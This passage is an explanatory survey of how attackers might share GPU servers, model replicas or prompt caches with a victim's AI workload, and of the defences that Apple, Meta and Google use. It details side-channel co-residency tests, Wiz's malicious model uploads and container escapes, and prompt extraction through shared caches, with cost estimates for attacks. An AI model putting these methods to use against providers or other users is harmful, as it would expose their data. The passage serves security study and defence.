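However, Microsoft has changed its hypervisor to limit what a processor flaw can expose. In 2018, researchers disclosed L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw that could let a VM read data left in the level 1 cache. Microsoft responded with HyperClear, which AWS cites as an example of the extensive changes some hypervisors needed. AWS says Nitro was already immune because it keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space.

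## Renting space on the GPU servers that run AI models

An attacker can rent space beside someone else's AI model only if the model's owner has left part of the server free. AI models mostly run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and a large model can need every GPU in a server. A small model may need only one GPU or a fraction of one, so the provider can rent out the rest of the server.

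### How much of a server a model takes up

A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally have to fit in GPU memory while it runs. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes. The NVIDIA H100 that Gu, Levine and colleagues tested in *Behind Bars* (2026) has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB.

| Parameters | Memory for the parameters | H100s needed, at least | GPUs left for strangers |
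|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | Part of one | Seven, and most of the eighth |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | One | Seven |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Two | Six |
| 300 billion | 600 GB | Eight | None |

A model with 400 billion parameters would not fit in one such server. Real models need more than these minimums because they also need memory for the requests they are answering. But storing the parameters in fewer bits reduces the memory needed. At eight bits each, the 70-billion-parameter model would just fit on one GPU.

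A company with a small but popular model might rent all eight GPUs on a server and run a copy on each, which leaves as little room for other customers as one huge model would.

When one customer rents all eight GPUs on a server, the provider can't place another customer's GPU VM there. It could in principle sell the leftover CPU cores to a VM without a GPU, but it would normally include them with the GPUs, much as the largest m6i instance takes up its whole host. An outsider could share a very large model's GPUs only by sending the model ordinary requests.

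### Who the neighbours can be

Providers sell GPU capacity in several ways, and each allows different neighbours.

| What the customer rents | Possible neighbours | What they may share |
|---|---|---|
| A whole server | None on the server | Network and storage outside it |
| A VM with one GPU of its own | Up to seven similar VMs on an eight-GPU server | The server's main memory and connections |
| A hardware slice of one GPU | Up to six others on the same H100, plus users of the other GPUs | The above, and some parts of the GPU |
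| A VM that takes turns on a GPU | One to five others on an NVIDIA A10 | The above, and most of the GPU, at different moments |
| A serverless GPU container | Other customers' containers, if the provider mixes them | Possibly the operating system and GPU driver |
| Hosting for an uploaded model | Other customers' models, if the provider mixes them | The above, and the provider's internal systems |

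NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into as many as seven hardware slices, each with its own processing units, cache and memory. *Flex-MIG* (2025) recommends it for small and medium models, but excludes large language models because they fill a GPU or need several. According to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025), the slices still share the connection to the rest of the server and the last-level TLB, a small store of recently used memory addresses.

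Other VMs share a GPU by taking turns, a few milliseconds at a time. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as sellers of such VMs. Many of these VMs use the A10, which has 24 GB of memory. Each VM usually gets 4 to 12 GB, so two to six VMs fit on one GPU. Customers often use them for virtual desktops and games, since MIG slices can't run graphics software, so an attacker looking for an AI model may end up sharing a GPU with someone running a game instead.

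A serverless GPU platform chooses which server runs a customer's container, as Cloud Run does. Depending on the provider, two customers' containers might run on separate GPUs in one server, share a GPU, or use the same GPU one after the other. An attacker might try to spread containers across the platform's servers by creating bursts of demand, which worked on Cloud Run in 2023. But those experiments used containers without GPUs, and their low cost depended on Google charging almost nothing for idle containers. An idle container that holds a GPU still keeps other customers off it, so a provider has more reason to charge for idle time.

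### Detecting a neighbour on another GPU

Researchers have found several ways to detect a neighbour on a GPU server, but in all of the experiments described here they controlled both the attacker and the victim. None of them got an attacker beside a stranger's model by launching instances and letting the provider place them. They usually assumed an attacker could do this, citing earlier studies of ordinary cloud servers. The results therefore show what an attacker could notice once sharing a server with the victim, but not how often an attacker would succeed in getting there.

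Customers who rent separate GPUs on the same server still share its main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from that memory while another GPU wrote to it. The reads slowed down when the second GPU's data was spread over many memory pages. When that GPU wrote 4 GB a second, using a large area of memory instead of a small one added about 80 nanoseconds to each read.

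Two cooperating programs exchanged 20 bits a second with almost no errors, so this channel would make a good co-residency test for researchers who control both GPUs. At that rate, the five-bit message that Ristenpart and colleagues sent through a shared disk would take a quarter of a second.

An attacker using this test would miss many neighbours. Servers often have two processors, each with its own memory controller. The victim's activity slowed the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds when their GPUs used the same controller, but by less than one nanosecond when they used different ones. If an eight-GPU server has four GPUs on each controller, an attacker with one GPU could detect neighbours on at most three of the other seven.

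The victim also has to write to main memory steadily. Models that kept part of their data in main memory were easy to detect, but a typical production system, which wrote in short bursts, was not. Song and colleagues ran these experiments on their own machines and a rented four-GPU server. They showed that the signal crosses between processes, containers and user accounts, which are less strongly separated than two customers' VMs.

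GPUs in one server may also have direct connections to each other, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which let GPUs working on the same task exchange data quickly. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that a VM could observe traffic between another VM's GPUs through NVLink's activity counters, even though the two VMs never communicated. The observing VM could identify which of 50 animated characters the other was drawing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 89%.

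The team ran the attack between two VMs on Google's cloud, but it created both VMs inside a single instance it had rented. The instance had four GPUs, and each VM got two. Google was therefore serving only one customer on one instance. The experiment showed that NVLink leaks information between VMs when it connects their GPUs. It did not establish whether Google would place two customers on connected GPUs, or leave the connection active if it did. The team tested only the first two generations of NVLink.

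### Detecting a neighbour on the same GPU

In 2022, *Spy in the GPU-box* suggested Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) as a defence against attacks between GPU users, because it gives each slice of the GPU its own path to memory. Researchers have since found several gaps in MIG. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites an earlier demonstration that programs in different slices could signal each other through the shared translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

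Gu and colleagues found another way for one slice of an H100 to detect activity in another. Whenever a program in one slice started a new task on the GPU, a certain kind of memory read in the other slices took about 0.7% longer. This slowdown is stable enough to measure, and AI models start GPU tasks constantly, with about 19,000 in a single run of one small language model.

The pattern of these delays also showed which of 20 language models the neighbour was running, with an average F1 score of 94%. Like Bolt's classification of ordinary workloads, this could help an attacker rule out the wrong neighbours but would not identify a model's owner.

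The method also worked on the newer H200. On the older A30 and A100, starting a task did not cause the delay, so an attacker would miss most neighbours running an ordinary AI model. Two cooperating programs could still signal each other on those GPUs. In all these tests, the researchers assigned both slices themselves.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it reads each part of main memory so that the system can move heavily used data closer. All the MIG slices share only a few hundred of these counters. When a program in one slice read about 360 to 380 separate memory pages, it used up the counters and disrupted the counting for a program in another slice. Cooperating programs could use this disruption to send about 8,500 bits a second between slices.

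The researchers ran their experiments on GH200 machines from CloudLab, a research testbed, and Lambda, a commercial GPU cloud. They note that users with separate slices of a GH200 run in containers that share one GPU driver, because NVIDIA's software for giving each VM its own driver does not support the GH200. Their threat model assumes that a provider would rent slices of one GH200 to unrelated customers.

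NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the findings a security issue, partly because untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. This seems right, since the attack uses the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's answer is more relevant to the *NVBleed* attack, because if every provider keeps untrusted customers from sharing NVLink, an attacker with a VM on the same server would have no NVLink traffic to observe.

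Some attacks need the attacker and victim to share a GPU, or a slice of one, with no hardware division between them. In *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's program took turns with an AI agent on an A100 and measured how long it had to wait. The researchers used their own deployments and made sure nobody else was using the GPU.

The measuring program tripled the agent's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. An operator would probably notice the slowdown. An attacker could also use it to confirm co-residency from outside by timing the agent's responses, as Varadarajan and colleagues did with a website. Fu and colleagues did not try this because their attacker does not send requests to the agent.

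Jin and colleagues came closest to observing real neighbours. They ran their attacks on their own server, set up to resemble Azure's, but they also rented shared-GPU VMs from Azure in the United Arab Emirates and from Alibaba in Beijing and Hangzhou. There they measured how much other programs disturbed the GPU's TLB and saw almost no activity.

Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks on real clouds would face little background noise. They argue that providers put few VMs on each GPU and that customers shut down expensive VMs as soon as they finish using them. Both are plausible, but a GPU with no other customers would produce the same quiet recordings, so the measurements don't show that the rented VMs had any neighbours. If GPUs are this quiet, an attacker would face less noise but also find fewer victims with each launch.

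### When customers upload their own models

Some services run AI models that customers upload, and a model file can contain ordinary program code. An attacker who uploads such a file can run code on the provider's servers without renting a VM. In 2024, the security company Wiz showed that an attacker could affect other customers of two such services without sharing a physical server with any of them.

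Wiz uploaded an altered copy of the language model GPT-2 to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. The copy was in Pickle, a format whose files can run code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned such files and flagged the dangerous ones but still ran them, because many customers used the format.

The model ran in a container on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over many machines. The researchers obtained the credentials of the machine hosting the container from inside it. These credentials let them list the cluster's containers and read secrets that could have given them access to more of the cluster.

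It is slightly unclear how far the researchers went. An incident entry by Wiz records that they reached other customers' models, apps and datasets, while Wiz's longer account mostly describes what an attacker could have done. In either case, Hugging Face's system had put the uploaded model on shared infrastructure. The researchers did not choose a machine or need to know which one held a particular customer's model.

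The second service was Replicate, which runs uploaded models packaged as containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers' container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own containers, which was connected to a central queue of requests from many customers. The researchers could insert commands into the connection to redirect a request and change the model's answer.

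Wiz planned the demonstration around a second account of its own, so it did not involve a stranger's data. But the queue served multiple customers, and a real attacker could have used it against any of them. Wiz reported the flaw to Replicate in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. The Hacker News covered the findings that May in *Replicate AI Service* (2024).

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz later escaped its containers through a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a specially built container open the host's files. The researchers used it at Replicate, where they found the password to the same central queue, and at DigitalOcean, where they found credentials for the Kubernetes cluster.

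A container escape gives an attacker access to whatever else is on the same host, so placement could matter. But in both cases the stolen credentials gave access to far more than one host. At DigitalOcean, they worked on a cluster with more than 700 machines. An attacker with such credentials needs only one successful launch, however many hosts the cluster has, so neither random nor sticky placement would help.

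NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers to run containers inside a VM or a sandbox such as gVisor, rather than rely on containers alone. If a provider does this well and also keeps its internal credentials away from customers' code, the attacker again has to get onto the victim's server, which is slower.

### What a GPU launch strategy would cost

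GPU VMs cost far more than small ordinary ones, but an attacker may have fewer servers to search. The random-placement formula combines the two effects. Suppose a single-GPU VM costs $3 an hour, the attacker keeps each one for an hour, and the victim's model runs on one server with room for another VM. The price and the pool sizes below are assumptions. The pool of 726 servers is the size of DigitalOcean's cluster, although some of those machines may not have had GPUs.

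| Assumed number of servers | Servers running the victim's model | Launches for an even chance | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 35 | $105 |
| 100 | 1 | 69 | $207 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | $21 |
| 726 | 1 | 503 | $1,509 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 693 | $2,079 |

With 1,000 servers, the search costs about $2,070, compared with the $18 calculated earlier for small ordinary VMs, because each launch costs about 115 times as much. With 100 servers, it costs about $200. A provider may well have only a hundred servers with a given GPU model in one region, so high prices alone would not stop a serious attacker.

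The bill also depends on how the provider charges. If it charged by the minute and each check took ten minutes, the 69 launches would cost about $35. Each check might take much longer if the attacker has to wait for the victim's model to receive requests.

Slices of a GPU are cheaper than whole GPUs, but some attacks require the right GPU as well as the right server. Suppose that the 100 servers have eight GPUs each, and that a slice costs a seventh as much as a whole GPU, or about $0.43 an hour. An even chance of landing on one particular GPU out of 800 would take 555 launches and cost about $238. That is close to the $207 for reaching the right server with whole GPUs, because there are eight times as many GPUs as servers but each launch costs a seventh as much.

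A shortage of GPUs could limit the attacker more than the price. The formula assumes that every server has room, but a provider whose GPUs are in heavy demand may have almost none free. Suppose only five of the 100 servers have a free GPU, one each. An attacker could rent all five for $15 an hour and would have a 5% chance of reaching the victim, if the victim is equally likely to be on any server. A sixth launch would fail, however much the attacker was willing to pay.

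The attacker would then have to wait for other customers to leave. If the victim has one GPU in a full eight-GPU server and each of the other seven customers stays for a week on average, one of them should leave after about a day. The attacker would still have to claim the free GPU before anyone else did, without knowing which server it was in.

Heavy demand also makes it harder to reach a victim's server by launching just after the victim, as on EC2 in 2008, because the victim may have taken the last free GPU there. An attacker could instead occupy space on many servers and wait for the victim to restart on one of them, as on Azure Functions, but holding one GPU in each of 50 servers would cost $3,600 a day at the assumed price.

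Providers can also limit how many GPUs an account may rent at once. With a limit of eight, 69 launches would take nine hourly batches and 503 would take 63, so the limit would delay an attacker by hours or days. Identity checks on new accounts would be a bigger obstacle. They would also be easier to justify for GPUs than for ordinary VMs, since few honest customers need dozens of GPUs within an hour of signing up.

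## Reaching the model copy that serves a victim's requests

Most users of large AI models send text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own servers and returns an answer. An attacker can sign up for the same service in minutes but, unlike the attackers in the GPU experiments, can't run programs on the servers.

A busy service runs many replicas of a model, each a complete working copy on one or more GPUs. Software called a router decides which replica answers each request. For an attacker who only sends requests, the router plays the role of the placement algorithm. The main difference is that a VM may stay on its host for months, while a request usually leaves its replica within seconds or minutes.

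Requests from different customers can share a batch, a group of requests that a GPU processes together because this is faster than handling them one by one. They can also share a prompt cache. A model splits a prompt (the text it receives) into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes numbers for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A replica can therefore save these numbers and reuse them for any later prompt with the same beginning, so the answer to that prompt starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can tell from a fast start that someone recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

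### Finding, landing and confirming without running code

The three tasks of a placement attack all have counterparts here.

| Task | Attacker who rents VMs | Attacker who sends requests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target | Work out its zone and instance type | Work out which service and model it uses |
| Land beside it | Launch instances and keep the ones that land well | Send requests and let the router choose |
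| Confirm | Slow down the host's memory or read a host fingerprint | Time the answers or check how many tokens came from the cache |

Finding the target is easier in one respect, because companies sometimes announce which model their product uses and the attacker can pick the same one. The attacker can't narrow the search further, because customers have no map of the replicas that run the model.

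An attacker can easily reach the model replica that serves a victim, but can't ensure that they keep sharing it. On EC2, an attacker could shut down the instances that weren't on the victim's physical machine and keep running the one that was. When a model has several replicas, the attacker's or the victim's next request may go to a different one.

The attacker loses the most capability at the third task, because using split locks and timestamp counters requires running code on the host. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the same text to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and noticed that the numbers sometimes differed slightly. They suspected that some of the differences came from different types of GPU. At best, these differences would let an attacker rule out some replicas.

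A cache hit on the victim's text is a better test, but the attacker has to guess the text first. Even a hit doesn't prove that the two customers share hardware, as tenants on a shared host did, because one cache could serve many replicas on different GPUs. DeepSeek, for example, has described keeping its cache on disk, which could allow this kind of sharing.

### How routing rules change the odds

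Suppose a service has 200 replicas and the router picks one at random for each request. By the random-placement formula, the chance that at least one of n requests reaches a particular replica is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^n

| Requests | Chance of reaching the replica |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 139 | 50% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 460 | 90% |

Each attempt to reach the victim's model copy costs far less than launching a VM. The chat models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024 cost $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, so 460 prompts of 5,000 tokens each would have cost between 12 and 58 cents. An attacker renting GPUs at $3 a launch would pay $417 for an even chance of reaching a particular server among 200.

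To share a batch with the victim's request, the attacker's request must be running on the same replica at the same time. The attacker would need 200 requests in progress at once for a 63% chance that at least one is on the right replica, and wouldn't know which one.

Cached computation lasts longer than the request that produced it, so an attacker can search the caches one probe at a time. Each probe also leaves a copy of the attacker's guess in the cache it reaches. After 20 probes, the attacker has about a 10% chance of having reached the replica that served the victim, and should expect about one hit on a copy left by an earlier probe. The attacker can't distinguish such a hit from one on the victim's copy, and would get it even if the guess were wrong.

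A router can instead choose the replica with the least work waiting. This spreads the attacker's requests more evenly, because each long request makes its replica busier and the next one goes elsewhere. If all 200 replicas were idle, 200 long requests sent together would reach every one, whereas random routing would reach about 127. EC2 tended to put an account's instances on different hosts, which helped attackers in the same way. On a busy service, other customers' requests would make the spread less even.

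Routing by prefix, the beginning of the prompt, improves an attacker's odds much more. If each replica has its own cache, only requests that reach the same replica can reuse its saved computation, so it is efficient to send prompts with the same beginning to the same replica. An attacker who guesses how the victim's prompt begins therefore reaches the victim's replica on the first attempt, whether the service has 200 replicas or 2,000. Unlike sticky placement, which limits an attacker to the same neighbours, prefix routing puts unrelated customers on the same replica whenever their prompts begin the same way.

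The attacker may not have to guess how the victim's prompts begin, because many applications put the same hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message. An attacker who uses the victim's application therefore sends prompts that begin the same way. A popular application would overload a single replica, so the router would have to spread its requests over several. If the router used five replicas, the attacker would need 11 requests, down from 460, for a 90% chance of reaching a particular one.

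*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) describes a key that OpenAI's customers can attach to a request to influence which cache server handles it. An application could give each user a different key to separate their requests, but two keys can still lead to the same server because the number of servers is limited.

### Shared caches on live services

Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from the victim account. They then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it from the attacker account and measured how long the first token of the answer took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts.

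Eight of the services cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI shared a cache only for its embedding model and kept a separate chat model cache for each organisation.

In most cases, one request from the victim account was enough for the test to detect caching. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure needed 25 requests. Gu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of random routing among servers with separate caches. If there were 25 caches, 25 random requests would put the prompt in about 64% of them. With 200 caches, the same 25 requests would reach only 12%. Where a single request was enough, the service probably had few caches, let its servers share one, or sent matching prompts to the same server.

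The audit got two customers' requests to share a cache on live services, but the researchers knew exactly what the victim had sent and when. An attacker trying to read a stranger's prompt has to guess it token by token, checking after each guess whether the cache contains a match.

Gu and colleagues could not make this work in practice because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token makes every later guess wrong. Even an attacker who identified each token with 99% accuracy would recover a whole 50-token secret only 61% of the time. Repeating a measurement doesn't improve accuracy much, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

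An attack is more plausible when the attacker already knows most of the prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) gives the example of a form in which only the customer's name is missing. The attacker could try likely names until one is correct.

### Attacks that start with a shared server

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs other users' prompts token by token. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), PromptPeek exploits caches that users share in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, and how such programs schedule requests. For example, if a program gives priority to requests that match its cache, the order of the answers can reveal a match even when the timing is noisy.

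PromptPeek attacks the serving software with the attacker and victim already using the same cache, so it gives no success rate for getting past a commercial service's router. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had a similar limitation. Gu and colleagues point out that its prompt extraction ran locally, without network delays, and cleared the cache between measurements. It also needed more than 200 measurements per token on average.

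A commercial service would be noisier because customers' requests compete with each other, which makes cache timing unreliable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) is about this problem.

*Quantamination* (2026) describes an attack that works when a service processes the attacker's and victim's requests in the same batch. Some services round a model's internal numbers to save memory and time, and choose a new rounding scale for each batch. If the whole batch uses one scale, the victim's text affects how the model rounds the attacker's numbers, which slightly changes the attacker's answer. By choosing inputs carefully and observing these changes, the attacker can recover information about the victim's text.

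The attack assumes a batch containing only one request from the attacker and one from the victim. On a service with 200 replicas and random routing, a single well-timed request would have at most a 0.5% chance of getting into the victim's batch. Larger batches would also mix in other customers' text.

| Work | What the attacker and victim shared | Was the meeting achieved on a live service? |
|---|---|---|
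| Gu and colleagues | A prompt cache | Yes, at seven providers, between the researchers' own accounts |
| Fahey | A prompt cache, reached through a reseller | Yes, at three providers, with a simulated victim |
| PromptPeek | A prompt cache in open-source serving software | No, assumed |
| *Quantamination* | A batch of two requests | No, assumed |

None of this work located the replica serving a particular victim, and the 2026 studies don't attempt to. In *CachePrune* (2026), for instance, the attacker is an ordinary customer who learns only whether a guess matched something in the cache, not where the match was. Many services may have no single replica to locate, because each of the victim's requests can go to a different one.

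An attacker who can watch the victim's internet traffic doesn't need to share a replica with the victim. *From Models to Services* cites a study by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' responses from the sizes of encrypted packets and inferred the topic of 55%. An ordinary customer of the same AI service doesn't have the access to the victim's network connection that this attack requires.

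### Rules for separating customers' caches

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic documented that their chat models shared caches only within an organisation, and DeepSeek documented a separate cache for each user. The test results were consistent with all three companies' documentation.

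Fahey repeated the test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025, using one model from each. All three state in their documentation that each organisation has a separate cache, and he found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly.

The separation failed when customers went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers. By default, OpenRouter logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's users as one organisation. Groq reported cached tokens from another user's prompt for all the attacker's probes. On Fireworks, responses to matching prompts started about 10% faster, a difference far too consistent to be chance. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of the probes hit the cache, but the prompts were random, so even these few hits showed that the separation was incomplete.

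OpenRouter also lets users choose which provider handles a request, so an attacker who knows which provider the victim uses can send every probe there. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but he received no further response after sending it.

Companies that run their own models can separate customers in software. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites vLLM's cache_salt field, introduced in version 0.9. The operator attaches a different value to each customer's requests, and two prompts can match in the cache only if their values also match. This stops the leak through the cache, but the customers' requests may still share a replica and a batch.

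Giving each user a separate cache reduces performance more when different users often send similar text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that in one collection of chatbot conversations, about 25% of the cached computation could be reused between users, compared with 7% within a single user's sessions. This was more overlap than Gu and colleagues had expected. They thought separation would have little effect on performance because unrelated users rarely send prompts with long matching beginnings. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% for a medium-sized model and by 8% to 39% for a larger one.

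That paper, *CacheSolidarity* and *CachePrune* all propose sharing only part of the cache. For example, a system prompt that thousands of people use can stay shared, while a user's name and address stay private. This should recover much of the lost speed, but the first and third designs rely on software to recognise what is sensitive, and a mistake would expose the text an attacker wants. For a service that handles medical or legal documents, full separation seems worth the delay.

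### Preventing insiders from steering a chosen user

So far the attacker has been an outsider and the provider has been honest. Apple, Meta and Google have built AI services that also try to protect users from the provider's own staff and from anyone who breaks into one of its machines. Such an attacker can compromise a convenient machine and then try to get the victim's requests sent there, instead of having to reach the machine that already serves the victim.

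Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), which describes the servers behind the AI features on its phones and computers, calls the defence against this "non-targetability". An attacker should not be able to target a particular user's data without attacking the system so broadly that someone is likely to notice. Trail of Bits, a security company, wrote in its commentary *PCC* (2024) that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before.

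Apple's design withholds from the router anything that would identify the user:

1. The user's device obtains credentials through blind signatures. It disguises a random number, Apple signs the disguised number, and the device removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but Apple can't tell which user it was for.
2. The device sends its encrypted request through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
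3. Apple's load balancer offers the device a small set of servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't offer a compromised server to a chosen person.
4. The device checks the servers' certificates and encrypts the request so that only that set can read it.

Apple also says outsiders can check statistically whether the load balancer's choices are fair, in case an attacker controls both the load balancer and a server. Apple rules out routing by content as well as by user. That excludes prefix routing, so Apple presumably gives up some of the speed that other services gain by sending similar prompts to the same replica.

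Even with non-targetability, a victim can eventually reach a compromised server. If one of 200 servers is compromised, a user who sends 200 requests has a 63% chance of reaching it at least once. The attacker can't make this happen sooner and has to pick out the victim's request from everyone else's by its content. If a device encrypts each request for five of the 200 servers instead of one, the share of all requests that the compromised server could decrypt, if it received them, rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

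*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) examined how Apple's devices use these credentials. Each device holds a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, which it spends on requests. The researchers found that the server handling a request receives enough information to link a one-time token to the long-lived one. An attacker who compromised a server could therefore work out which of the requests it received came from the same device. The tokens wouldn't reveal whose device it was, but if one request contained the user's name, the attacker could attach that name to the others.

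They also used the same "one-time" token between two and five times, and found that Apple's servers skipped some checks described in its documentation or source code. The running system can therefore differ from the published design in ways that affect anonymity, though none of this would let an attacker choose where a victim's requests go.

In 2026, Apple began running some of these services on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says non-targetability is still a requirement, but the full protections would be phased in during a summer preview. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware involved, which should make it harder to add a compromised machine undetected.

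### Meta's retry limits and the flaws in its first version

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a similar system for tasks such as summarising messages. The phone gets an anonymous credential and connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. A Meta gateway then picks a machine without access to the user's identity.

After that, some features send their traffic straight to the chosen machine, which can reveal the user's internet address to Meta. For these connections, Meta relies on random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of machines to choose from. The limits matter because an insider could keep breaking a victim's connection until the phone picked a compromised machine. Under the routing formula, if one of 200 machines were compromised, five attempts would reach it 2.5% of the time and 460 attempts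 would reach it 90% of the time. If there were ten machines, five attempts would reach it 41% of the time.

Before launching Private Processing in WhatsApp, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an insider could send a chosen user's requests to a chosen machine. In one, Meta's credential server would give only that user a credential with a fault the phone could not detect. The credential would fail the check when the user later presented it, and the insider could redirect every request that failed this way.

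Another attack gave each user a different encryption key, so the key revealed who had sent a request. Meta fixed both problems before launch, and Fastly now distributes the keys so that Meta can't give one person a different key.

The reviewers left a slower attack unresolved. WhatsApp users normally connect through the nearest of about 100 Meta sites. An insider could direct all requests from the victim's region to one data centre, reduce the number of machines running there, and match the time the victim's phone fetched a credential with the time someone used one. To check the match, the insider could send the victim messages that trigger an AI request. This resembles the old EC2 attack, in which the attacker narrowed the search to one zone and provoked the victim into launching a server.

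Hess and colleagues rated this finding as informational, and Meta replied that such timing attacks would be difficult once many people were using the service. That is reasonable for busy regions but less reassuring for a region where only a few people use the feature at a given hour. Meta also planned to weaken the link between fetching a credential and first using it.

### Google's relays and the problem of timing

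In *Private AI Compute*, Google announced a comparable service that helps its Pixel phones with tasks such as summarising recordings. NCC Group reviewed the service for Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that phones use blind signatures and connect through relays at Cloudflare or Fastly. Each prompt starts a new session, so Google can't easily tell that two prompts came from the same person.

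Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee but can't fully protect users from Google as a whole. If Google ran altered software that copied users' data, only the relays would still prevent it from singling out a particular person. Google and a relay operator could defeat that protection by working together, since Google can see the request and the operator can see the address. The reviewers thought this was most likely to happen through a court order.

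The reviewers considered timing the most prominent remaining privacy risk, although they rated it hard to exploit. A phone has to identify itself when it obtains a credential, so if only one person is using the service at that moment, Google could work out who sent the next anonymous request. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents, or always sends two requests together, could also stand out over time. Google answered that the traffic of many users hides these patterns, and the reviewers understood that it was working on a further fix.

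Encryption also leaves the length of each request and answer visible, because Google's system doesn't pad them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that applications handling especially sensitive data add padding before encryption, which would make an unusually long document harder to recognise.
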